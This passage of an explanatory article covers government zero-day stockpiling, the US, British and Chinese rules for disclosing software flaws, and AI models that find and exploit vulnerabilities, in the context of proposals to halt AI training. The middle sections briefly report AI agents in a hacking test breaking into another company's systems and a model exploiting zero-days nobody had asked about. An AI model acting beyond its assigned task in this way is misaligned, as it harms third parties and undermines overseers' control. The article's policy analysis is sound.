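# Intelligence agencies' zero-day stockpiles and proposals to halt AI over its hacking ability

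## Zero-days, exploits and the idea of halting AI at a set level of hacking ability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Governments search for vulnerabilities and buy them, either to get them repaired or to break into other people's computers. Intelligence and police agencies in several countries keep some of the vulnerabilities they find secret so that they can go on using them. AI systems now find vulnerabilities by the thousand and can write the code that exploits them. Some people who fear where this leads propose a halt, meaning an agreed or imposed stop to training more capable AI models once models reach a set level of hacking ability. Such a halt would stop the development of tools that the agencies might want.

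### From discovery to patch

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a mail server, the program that receives and stores an organisation's email, to ministries, hospitals and banks in forty countries. The program has a vulnerability, a line of code that fails to check the size of an incoming calendar invitation. Nobody at the company has noticed it, so no fix exists. While that remains true, the vulnerability is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

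An analyst at a signals intelligence agency finds the vulnerable line of code in March. At this point she knows about the vulnerability but has no way to use it. A colleague needs another six weeks to write an exploit, which is code that uses the vulnerability to gain access, and to make it run without crashing the server and alerting its owner.

The agency faces what officials call an equities decision, a choice between defence and offence. It can disclose the vulnerability to the company, which can then write a patch, a change to the program that closes the hole, or it can retain the vulnerability by keeping quiet. The agency in this story retains it and adds the exploit to its stockpile, a secret store of zero-days and exploits for later use. For two years its operators read the mail of one foreign ministry, while every hospital with the same mail server is open to anyone else who finds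 the same flaw.

In the third year, a researcher at a security firm finds the vulnerability independently, an event known as rediscovery, and reports it. The company issues a patch within a month, and the vulnerability is no longer a zero-day. The exploit still works against customers who have not installed the patch, and some will take a long time to do so. A target could also have discovered the vulnerability earlier and used it against someone else, because each use of an exploit gives the target a chance to notice it and work out the vulnerability behind it.

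### "Nobody but us"

In the Second World War, the Allies could attack Enigma, the German cipher machine, without weakening SIGABA, the American one they were protecting. Buchanan uses this example in *Nobody But Us*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, to show what has changed. Rival governments now run the same operating systems, criminals and ministers carry the same phones, and everyone's traffic passes through the same routers. As the security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2014), "fixing us means fixing them". An agency that leaves a flaw in Windows unfixed so that it can read a foreign army's files also leaves its own government's computers exposed.

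The US National Security Agency (NSA) has to do both jobs, and for years it handled the conflict between them with a test called "nobody but us", or NOBUS. The agency aimed to close the holes that rivals could use and keep those that only the United States was likely to find or able to exploit. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that was useless without "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement". Few others had that much computing power, so in his view the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness patched.

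Hayden's example is an easy case because only someone with a building full of hardware could use the secret. A flaw in a mail server has no such protection, so an official applying the test has to guess how likely a Chinese or Russian team is to read the same code and see the same mistake. Schneier's essay argues that the answer depends on how vulnerabilities are spread through software. If they were rare, each patch would disarm every attacker at once. They seem to be plentiful, so American and Chinese teams will mostly find different ones, and any single patch gives less protection. But some are much easier to find than others, and separate researchers tend to find the same one at about the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Schneier concluded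 that the government should disclose almost all the vulnerabilities it finds.

In 2017, Buchanan thought the period in which the test worked was already ending, because rivals had become more skilled, technology companies were encrypting by default, and secret tools had leaked. He was not writing about AI models, but a model that finds vulnerabilities for anyone who asks makes the official's guess even harder, since "nobody" would then have to include everyone with access to the model.

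Zero-days are only one of the ways states break into computer systems. Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used at least five by Buchanan's count, a number he calls unprecedented for a single operation. *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2016) quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, telling a conference that year that operations built on zero-days are "not that common". He said persistence and stolen credentials are more useful against large corporate networks. Joyce had reasons to play down the stockpile, but his point is plausible, and it limits how much any agency would lose if its secret flaws became known.

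### What AI models can find and exploit

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic first gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, under a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important systems before other models caught up. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

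The team placed a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where something might go wrong and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote up the flaw with a demonstration. A second run of the model screened out findings that were real but trivial. This process found a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The mistake would let a stranger crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

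Finding a flaw and building an exploit are different skills, and Mythos Preview improved more on the second. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same exercise. Firefox's makers had already patched these flaws, so the exercise tested only exploit-building. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one in the morning. The model also found a memory flaw in a program that keeps customers separate on shared cloud computers, but could not build a working exploit for it.

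Carlini and colleagues also wrote that nobody had explicitly trained the model to do this. They said the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing patches. If that is right, it is hard to limit hacking ability separately from general ability, and a halt aimed at hacking would also halt general gains.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, since more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and the company would not describe them. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and David Lie complained of a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model raised false alarms. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's public dashboard, its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per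 cent as real. That rate is a little flattering because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will probably never fix, and the company sends the most serious candidates for review first. Even so, it makes it unlikely that most of the models' findings are false alarms. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, but knew of patches for only 629, or about one in eight.

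In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that the advance in AI hacking ability was not sudden at all. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic and OpenAI belong. An AI agent had found a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024. Berkeley researchers using commercial models had found 15 zero-days in the spring of 2025, and Google's Big Sleep system had found about 20 by that summer. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. Epoch AI was unsure about discovery. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also put up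 to $100 million of computing credit into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, tried the new model, they got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, since discovery had been improving for two years before exploit-building improved sharply.

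OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon drew about level with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Epoch AI notes, however, that some early comparisons used a weaker, preliminary version of Mythos Preview. The institute had estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found both models well above that trend.

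In April the AI Security Institute would say only that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. It then built Zero Energy, a harder simulated company network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

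### A halt that depends on a measurement

A proposal to halt AI at a given level of hacking ability must specify a measurable capability, who measures it, and the level that triggers a halt. OpenAI's internal rules specify all three, and in August 2026 the company had to apply them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a level of hacking ability called "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity for many well-defended, important systems without human guidance, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI does the measuring itself. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Any halt depends on whether safeguards are adequate. A model at the lower "High" level must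 not be released to users until they are, and a model at "Critical" also needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also reported that during one test the model had found and used two zero-days nobody had asked about. According to the same document, OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models for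 two weeks and some larger runs for longer, had restarted the largest on 28 August, and planned to release Astra soon.

The rating was only part of the reason for these pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites an accident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The two-week pause followed that break-in. Testers also saw somewhat different results. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and take control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", but if the trigger for a pause depends on that word, the choice of tester could decide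 whether the pause happens.

It also matters whether training, release or use stops. A halt, as the term is used here, stops training and so prevents new models from being made. Anthropic's decision in April stopped only the public release of Mythos Preview, which was finished and which the company and its partners were using every day. OpenAI limited the use of Astra by opening its most advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers, while other customers can use the model without all of its abilities. An intelligence agency could accept limits on release or use if it had private access to the model. A halt on training would deny it the next model along with everybody else, unless the rule made an exception for it.

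OpenAI set its own trigger for stopping, took its own measurements and decided when to start again. Treaty and red-line proposals would give governments some or all control over those decisions, but the governments with the most advanced AI also run some of the most active hacking agencies. Those agencies rely on secret software flaws, so they might oppose halting AI that can find them.

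## How the United States decides whether to disclose or keep a vulnerability

The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose or keep a zero-day, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An agency that finds one must submit it to a group of agencies, some of which defend computers and some of which break into them, and they decide together. The process is White House policy, and the only part Congress has put into law is a requirement to report on it. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that a president can therefore change the rest, provided the administration tells the congressional intelligence committees.

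### Origins

A 2008 presidential directive on cybersecurity led to a joint plan for defending government information systems, and the plan called for a way to handle vulnerabilities. Several agencies already had their own procedures, but the government had no common policy until 2010, and that policy stayed classified. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained in redacted form through a lawsuit, already contains most of the present process, with a secretariat at the NSA, a board of agency representatives, and a majority vote when the representatives cannot agree.

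The agencies largely ignored the review process for about three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that the NSA internally reviewed the vulnerabilities it found, but that its reviews did not reach the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

The public learned of the process in April 2014 because of the Heartbleed flaw. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied the report. It supported its denial by revealing that the process existed and was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". Daniel then listed on the White House blog the questions he wanted answered before he would agree to keep a vulnerability secret, including how badly the government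 needed the intelligence and whether it could get it another way.

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA hacking tools, and Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links that leak to the demands for openness that followed. In November 2017 the Trump administration published a new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity, whereas the 2010 policy focused on the government's own interests. The charter lets the government keep a flaw secret only if it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. It also put the National Security Council in charge of the process.

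### From submission to decision

Under the charter, a vulnerability enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means found since February 2010, when the first policy took effect, though agencies may choose to submit older ones. The rule covers vulnerabilities found by government staff and by contractors working for the government. It does not cover errors in how a sound product was set up.

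The agency holding the flaw sends the secretariat a description, a list of the affected products, and a recommendation to disclose or retain. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies, which have five days to say whether either choice would affect their work. If the agencies disagree, their specialists try to reach an agreement. If they can't, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

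The board meets monthly and has representatives from ten agencies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense. The NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking command, take part through the Department of Defense, and the FBI through the Department of Justice. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.

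If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it has seven business days to tell the maker. If the board votes to retain it, the board reviews the flaw every year until it decides to disclose it, the flaw becomes public, or somebody patches it. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using a retained flaw, the members have one business day to reconsider. According to Zero Day, the board can also choose a middle option, such as warning only selected organisations, limiting how agencies use the flaw, or telling the maker by "indirect means", a phrase the government has not explained.

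Civil liberties groups objected that nobody on the board represents the public. Departments such as Commerce and the Treasury have reason to worry about American companies, so the intelligence agencies cannot assume they will have a majority. But an aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the process, told Zero Day that the public cannot see how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

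The NSA's role as secretariat is also awkward, because the agency is likely to submit many of the flaws and to want to keep some of them. The 2010 policy gave the job to the NSA's defensive half, the Information Assurance Directorate, and told it to stay neutral. The secretariat has no extra vote, but it keeps the records and circulates the cases.

### The mail server before the board

Suppose the analyst who found the flaw in the mail server works for the NSA, and her agency recommends keeping the flaw secret so that it can read the foreign ministry's email. The charter lists four groups of considerations for the board: defence; intelligence, police and military use; relations with industry; and relations with other countries.

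The defensive considerations favour disclosure. The board starts with where and how widely the product is used. Hospitals and banks run this server, so Homeland Security and the Treasury both have a stake. An attacker can exploit the flaw by sending a calendar invitation, without a password or physical access, and a successful attack exposes an organisation's whole correspondence. The missing size check is a familiar kind of mistake, so somebody else is more likely to notice it.

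Under the charter, officials also consider the effects of a patch. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. If the hospitals took a year to install the patch, disclosure would leave them more exposed that year to anyone who had studied it. Slow patching by the public can therefore be a reason to keep a vulnerability secret.

Next the board considers what the exploit is worth to the agencies. The NSA would describe the foreign ministry and the intelligence it expects to collect there. The other members should ask whether the agency could read the same mail with a stolen password, which Rob Joyce said in 2016 was often the better method against large networks. They should also ask whether telling the company would reveal how the NSA works. The last two groups of questions concern the embarrassment if the story came out, because the company and the other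 governments that run the server would learn that the company's own government had left its customers exposed.

The charter does not assign weights to these answers. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. She said even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk of a flaw, because it cannot tell how many other firms have built the code into medical devices or banking machines. On the facts given here, the presumption of disclosure should hold unless the ministry is a very important target and the NSA has no other way to access it. A board that trusted the NSA's account of the target might still vote to keep the flaw secret for a year and then review the decision.

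### Flaws that never reach the board

The government does not put every vulnerability it holds through this procedure. If an agency buys a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, or receives one from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, the agreement can keep the flaw out of review. Sellers want this when they hope to sell the same flaw to other customers. The agency must still report the exclusion to the head of the board and tell the other members how many flaws it has excluded, but those members have no say in what happens to the flaws.

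In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open an iPhone belonging to one of the San Bernardino attackers. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method but not the technical details. Exempting such purchases from review gives an agency a reason to buy access to a flaw it could have found itself, because it then doesn't have to argue for keeping the flaw secret.

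The board also does not review flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. This exception does not harm defence, because a review would only delay the repair.

### What the published numbers count

In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the vulnerabilities that passed through its internal review. The figure covered only flaws in products made or used in the United States. The agency said the rest included some that makers had fixed before it could notify them. The percentage counts a flaw in an obscure printer the same as one in Windows. It also doesn't show how long the NSA held each flaw before disclosing it, so the disclosures could include vulnerabilities the agency had exploited for years.

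The first official total came a decade later, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reported 39 disclosures to makers or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The law also requires the office to report how many of the disclosed flaws were later patched, but the office said that the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

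It did not reveal how many flaws the board kept. If the NSA's 91 per cent disclosure rate had applied to the new cases, the board would have considered about 32, disclosed 29 and kept three. At that rate, the ten older flaws it released in 2023 would amount to more than three years of retentions. Either the board used to see many more cases, or it used to keep a larger share of them, or it cleared a backlog that year. The two figures count different things, so they cannot show which explanation is right, but they are hard to reconcile with a stockpile that grows by only two or three reviewed flaws a year. Any flaws bought under secrecy agreements would add to that number.

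The reporting duty goes back to 2018, but the 2023 appendix was the only one available to the public when Senator Wyden published it in January 2025. The office does not appear to have published a total for any later year. Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report with more numbers, including how many flaws agencies excluded from review. Wyden's office told Zero Day that even the classified reports do not give the committees enough information to oversee the process.

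### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known case against keeping a vulnerability secret is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. In May 2017 the Washington Post reported, citing former officials, that the agency had used it for more than five years and had considered the flaw dangerous enough to debate telling Microsoft. The agency told Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the exploit. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

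On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. It locked the files on each computer and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as North Korean. In June, NotPetya, a destructive program that the same governments attributed to the Russian military, also used EternalBlue.

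EternalBlue shows a weakness in the "nobody but us" test. The NSA may have been right that no rival would find the flaw independently, since no public evidence shows that anyone did before the theft. But a flaw can also be stolen, so an agency that keeps one relies on its own security as well as on its rivals' ignorance. The NSA's security failed more than once in this period. The Shadow Brokers had already exposed a zero-day in Cisco firewalls in August 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a former White House cybersecurity official, criticised the agency for not having told Cisco, assuming the tool was the NSA's.

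If the Post's timing is right, the NSA knew about the flaw by about 2012. According to Daniel, agencies outside the NSA were not taking part in any review in those years. EternalBlue is therefore weaker evidence of how a working board decides than of what happens without one. But the board was active from 2014, and the flaw stayed secret for about three more years. The public does not know whether the members ever voted on it.

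The government's defenders point out that WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for two months. Earlier disclosure would therefore not have saved everyone, but it would have saved many, because far more computers install a patch over five years than over two months. Disclosure in 2012 would also have left the thieves with an exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had long since repaired.

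Joyce, who had left the NSA's hacking unit to become White House cybersecurity coordinator, made a broader defence in a blog post published with the new charter in November 2017. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him on the need to act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". According to Fortune, supporters of stockpiling had made a related argument the year before: as more of the world's messages are strongly encrypted, breaking into the device at either end may be the only way left to read them. These arguments support keeping some vulnerabilities, but they do little to settle whether the flaw behind EternalBlue, which was present in nearly every Windows computer, should have been one of them.

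### Britain's process

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published an account of its own equities process in November 2018. That process also starts from a presumption of disclosure and requires a review of each retained flaw at least once a year. A technical panel considers each case first, and any disagreement goes to a board chaired by a senior official, usually from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The centre's chief executive oversees the process, and the hardest cases can go to the director of GCHQ and the Foreign Secretary. British decisions therefore stay much closer to a single intelligence agency than American ones, which need the agreement of departments that do no spying. But Britain has stronger outside oversight, because the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, checks how the process is working. Britain also exempts flaws from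 review if an ally has already reviewed them and passed them on, so allied agencies can rely on each other's judgement.

### When a machine submits thousands

The American process disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in a year. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found 231 flaws in SharePoint alone that Microsoft rated "critical" or "important", according to an internal slide described in a ProPublica report that Techdirt republished. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that by 13 November the number of vulnerabilities made public in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025.

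The VEP does not cover most of these flaws, because it binds the government and its contractors. Anthropic can report what it finds directly to the software's maintainers. But an agency that runs such a model itself counts as having discovered whatever the model finds, and must submit every flaw that meets the threshold. Suppose it submitted 5,000 in a year, about as many as Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by early November. The secretariat would circulate 20 every working day, and each member would have about 100 awaiting an answer at any time. If members disagreed over one in ten, the board would face some 40 disputes at every monthly meeting. If it kept 9 per cent secret, it would add 450 flaws a year to those due for annual review.

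A backlog in this process would favour secrecy, because the 2010 policy forbids agencies to share a vulnerability outside the government until the process has run. Makers would not be told about flaws awaiting review, even if nobody had voted to keep them secret. As a partial remedy, the policy lets the board adopt a rule under which the specialists' unanimous recommendation to disclose a flaw takes effect at once. Easy disclosures would then not have to wait for a meeting, and the board could spend its time on the flaws that some agency wants to keep. The specialists would still have to confirm that each finding was real and agree on what to do with it.

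Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the United States must change how it keeps vulnerabilities for offensive operations because AI will find so many of them. In the subtitle, they write of moving beyond the VEP altogether. Their argument carries some weight because Daniel helped revive the process while he was in the White House.

In July, Healey's *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026) compared the near future with the early 2000s, when self-spreading programs took down large parts of the internet every few months because most computers shared the same holes. Five years ago, by his figures, about ten months passed between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its first confirmed use by attackers. The gap is now three hours, while organisations take an average of 243 days to install a patch. Not every unpatched organisation is attacked,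 but these figures make the board's choice harder, because disclosure lets attackers use a vulnerability before most users have patched it, while secrecy leaves everyone exposed to the next person who finds it with an AI model. Healey expects "years of hell" before a good end state, with old software burned away in what Joyce has called a great cleansing forest fire.

With thousands of cases and little time for each, members would decide most of them by following the starting presumption, which currently favours disclosure. In early 2025 Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing it, so that agencies would keep flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them. Members could still argue each case on its facts after such a change if they handled a few dozen a year, but with 5,000 cases, agencies would add most of the flaws to their stockpile almost automatically.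 Rapid7, a security company, has called for updates to the process.

AI weakens the board's intermediate options too. The board could once protect some users, while keeping the flaw usable against others, by warning a few selected organisations or giving the maker a hint. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer who found that his AI agents could work out an exploit before any patch was public, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. If a rumour is enough, the board cannot warn a dozen banks about a flaw in their mail server and expect the details to stay among them, so it is left to choose between telling everyone and telling no one.

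Former officials from the offensive side have also warned about AI's hacking ability. Morgan Adamski worked at the NSA before she became executive director of US Cyber Command. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported that in March 2026 she, the security entrepreneur Kevin Mandia and the researcher Alex Stamos warned of two to three years of upheaval in which AI finds flaws far faster than defenders can respond. Stamos said AI companies already knew of thousands of bugs that they lacked the capacity to verify or patch. He thought models might produce exploits as good as EternalBlue within a year, and that it might be six months or more before AI could reliably turn a flaw into working attack code that defeats modern protections. Eleven days after the article appeared, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had a much improved ability to build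 exploits.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The Trump administration has mainly responded by creating a second channel and leaving the VEP unchanged. In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the National Cyber Director, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate how government and industry identify, confirm and repair flaws. Companies can choose whether to participate.

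The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It was meant to save companies from scanning the same software twice and to tell defenders what to fix first. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that it had already begun to take in vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a vulnerability. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not said at the launch which agency would handle day-to-day operations or how it would protect the reports.

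Within a month the plan had shrunk. A CISA fact sheet of 14 August described Gold Eagle as a layer that sorts reports and removes duplicates before passing them to VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating disclosure. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) collects the main objections. Critics doubted that the Treasury had the authority to coordinate such work, or that the team behind VINCE could handle reports as fast as AI produces them. They also feared that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

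That modest help would address part of the problem, but increasingly there are too few people to fix the vulnerabilities, and sorting reports better does not give volunteer maintainers more time. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, Anthropic had reported 2,300 vulnerabilities to open-source projects by the start of September, of which 421 were known to be patched. Two months later, the number reported had more than doubled, while the number known to be patched had risen by only about half.

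Companies have their own reasons not to disclose flaws. In Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, a lawyer warned that a bank that reports a flaw in its systems may be creating evidence for a regulator or a customer's lawsuit. The federal law that protects companies from liability when they share such information was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress acted.

An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* criticized the executive order for setting out how the government will assess the hacking ability of AI models but not how to disclose the flaws the models find. Disclose.io promotes disclosure routes, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap, but the gap bears directly on equities decisions. The order provides for developers to give the government advance access to new models for up to 30 days. If an intelligence agency used a model to find a flaw during that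 time, the flaw would be a government discovery, and the agency could ask the board to let it keep the flaw secret. Companies send reports to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse so that flaws can be fixed. But the NSA helped to form the clearinghouse, serves as the VEP's secretariat and runs its own hacking operations, so a company has reason to ask, before reporting an unpatched flaw, who else in the government will be able to read the report.

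## How China's 2021 rules bring vulnerabilities to the state

Unlike the American process, which covers vulnerabilities the government already holds, China's rules cover those held by private companies. Under the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the state within two days, usually well before it can finish a patch. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the "industry ministry" below), the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the regulations together on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September.

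Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, says the official aim is to get flaws patched and made public promptly. Foreign critics expected the rules to supply Chinese intelligence with zero-days as well.

### Who must report

The two-day deadline applies to "network product providers", the companies that supply hardware or software. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a commentary by Duan and Xie for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, lists their duties. A provider that finds or hears of a flaw in its product must check the flaw, assess the damage, fix it promptly and report it on the industry ministry's platform. It must also warn the supplier of any faulty component and tell customers how to protect themselves.

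Network operators have lighter duties. The term covers nearly every business with an office network, according to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* (2021). Operators must repair flaws in their own systems, but Duan and Xie list no requirement for them to report those flaws within two days.

The rules encourage but do not require independent researchers to report flaws to the maker. They also invite researchers to file flaws with any of four state databases. One belongs to the China Information Security Assessment Center, part of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service.

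| Group | Two-day report to the industry ministry | Other main duties | Largest fine on an organisation in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of hardware and software | Required for their own products | Repair the flaw; warn customers and component suppliers | 500,000 yuan |
| Network operators | Not listed | Repair flaws in their own systems | 100,000 yuan, or 1 million for critical infrastructure |
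| Researchers and platforms that collect flaws | Encouraged | Obey the limits on publishing; register any collection platform | 100,000 yuan, and possible loss of licence |

English-language accounts often miss the difference between the first and last rows. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the duty as covering every vulnerability anyone discovers. So does *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by the USCC, which advises the US Congress. On the lawyers' reading, both overstate the duty.

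In practice the gap is narrow, as Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso explain in *Sleight of hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed has to tell the maker, and the maker must then tell the ministry. The study calls the result "near total collection" of the vulnerabilities discovered in China. A researcher can still keep a flaw from the state by telling nobody, or by telling only a maker that does no business there.

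### What researchers may publish, and to whom

Article 9 bars researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the case with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which decide on publication. When researchers publish, they must release the remedy at the same time. They may not exaggerate the danger or release tools made for attacking. During major national events, they need police approval to publish.

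Most of this resembles normal practice among security researchers everywhere, who usually give a maker time to write a patch. The ban on telling foreigners is more unusual. A researcher may report an unpublished flaw to a foreign company that makes the product, but to no other organisation or person abroad. For example, a Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in a German firm's router can warn the firm, but not the German government or the hospitals that use the router.

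Another provision, Article 4, is less strict than one English summary suggested. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* summarised it as making it illegal to collect, sell or publish information on vulnerabilities. The wording quoted by The Hacker News (2021) bans doing so "illegally", so Article 4 does not outlaw ordinary research, though it does not make clear which activities are illegal.

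Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, told The Record that the requirement to hand over technical details within two days was "the most troubling part of the law". Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist, worried more that other governments would copy the law and each build a store of unpatched flaws that its enemies could steal. Critics of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse raised the same fear about the United States five years later. Moussouris also pointed to Western bug bounty platforms, which pay researchers for flaws on behalf of software companies. If the platforms complied to keep their Chinese researchers, she said, Beijing would also learn of flaws in the products of non-Chinese companies.

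### Alibaba and Log4j

A fine of 500,000 yuan was worth about $77,000 in 2021, which is trivial for a large technology company. The fines are based on the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended on 28 October 2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), so the amounts may have changed. The ministry can also apply pressure in other ways, as it did to Alibaba within four months of the rules taking effect.

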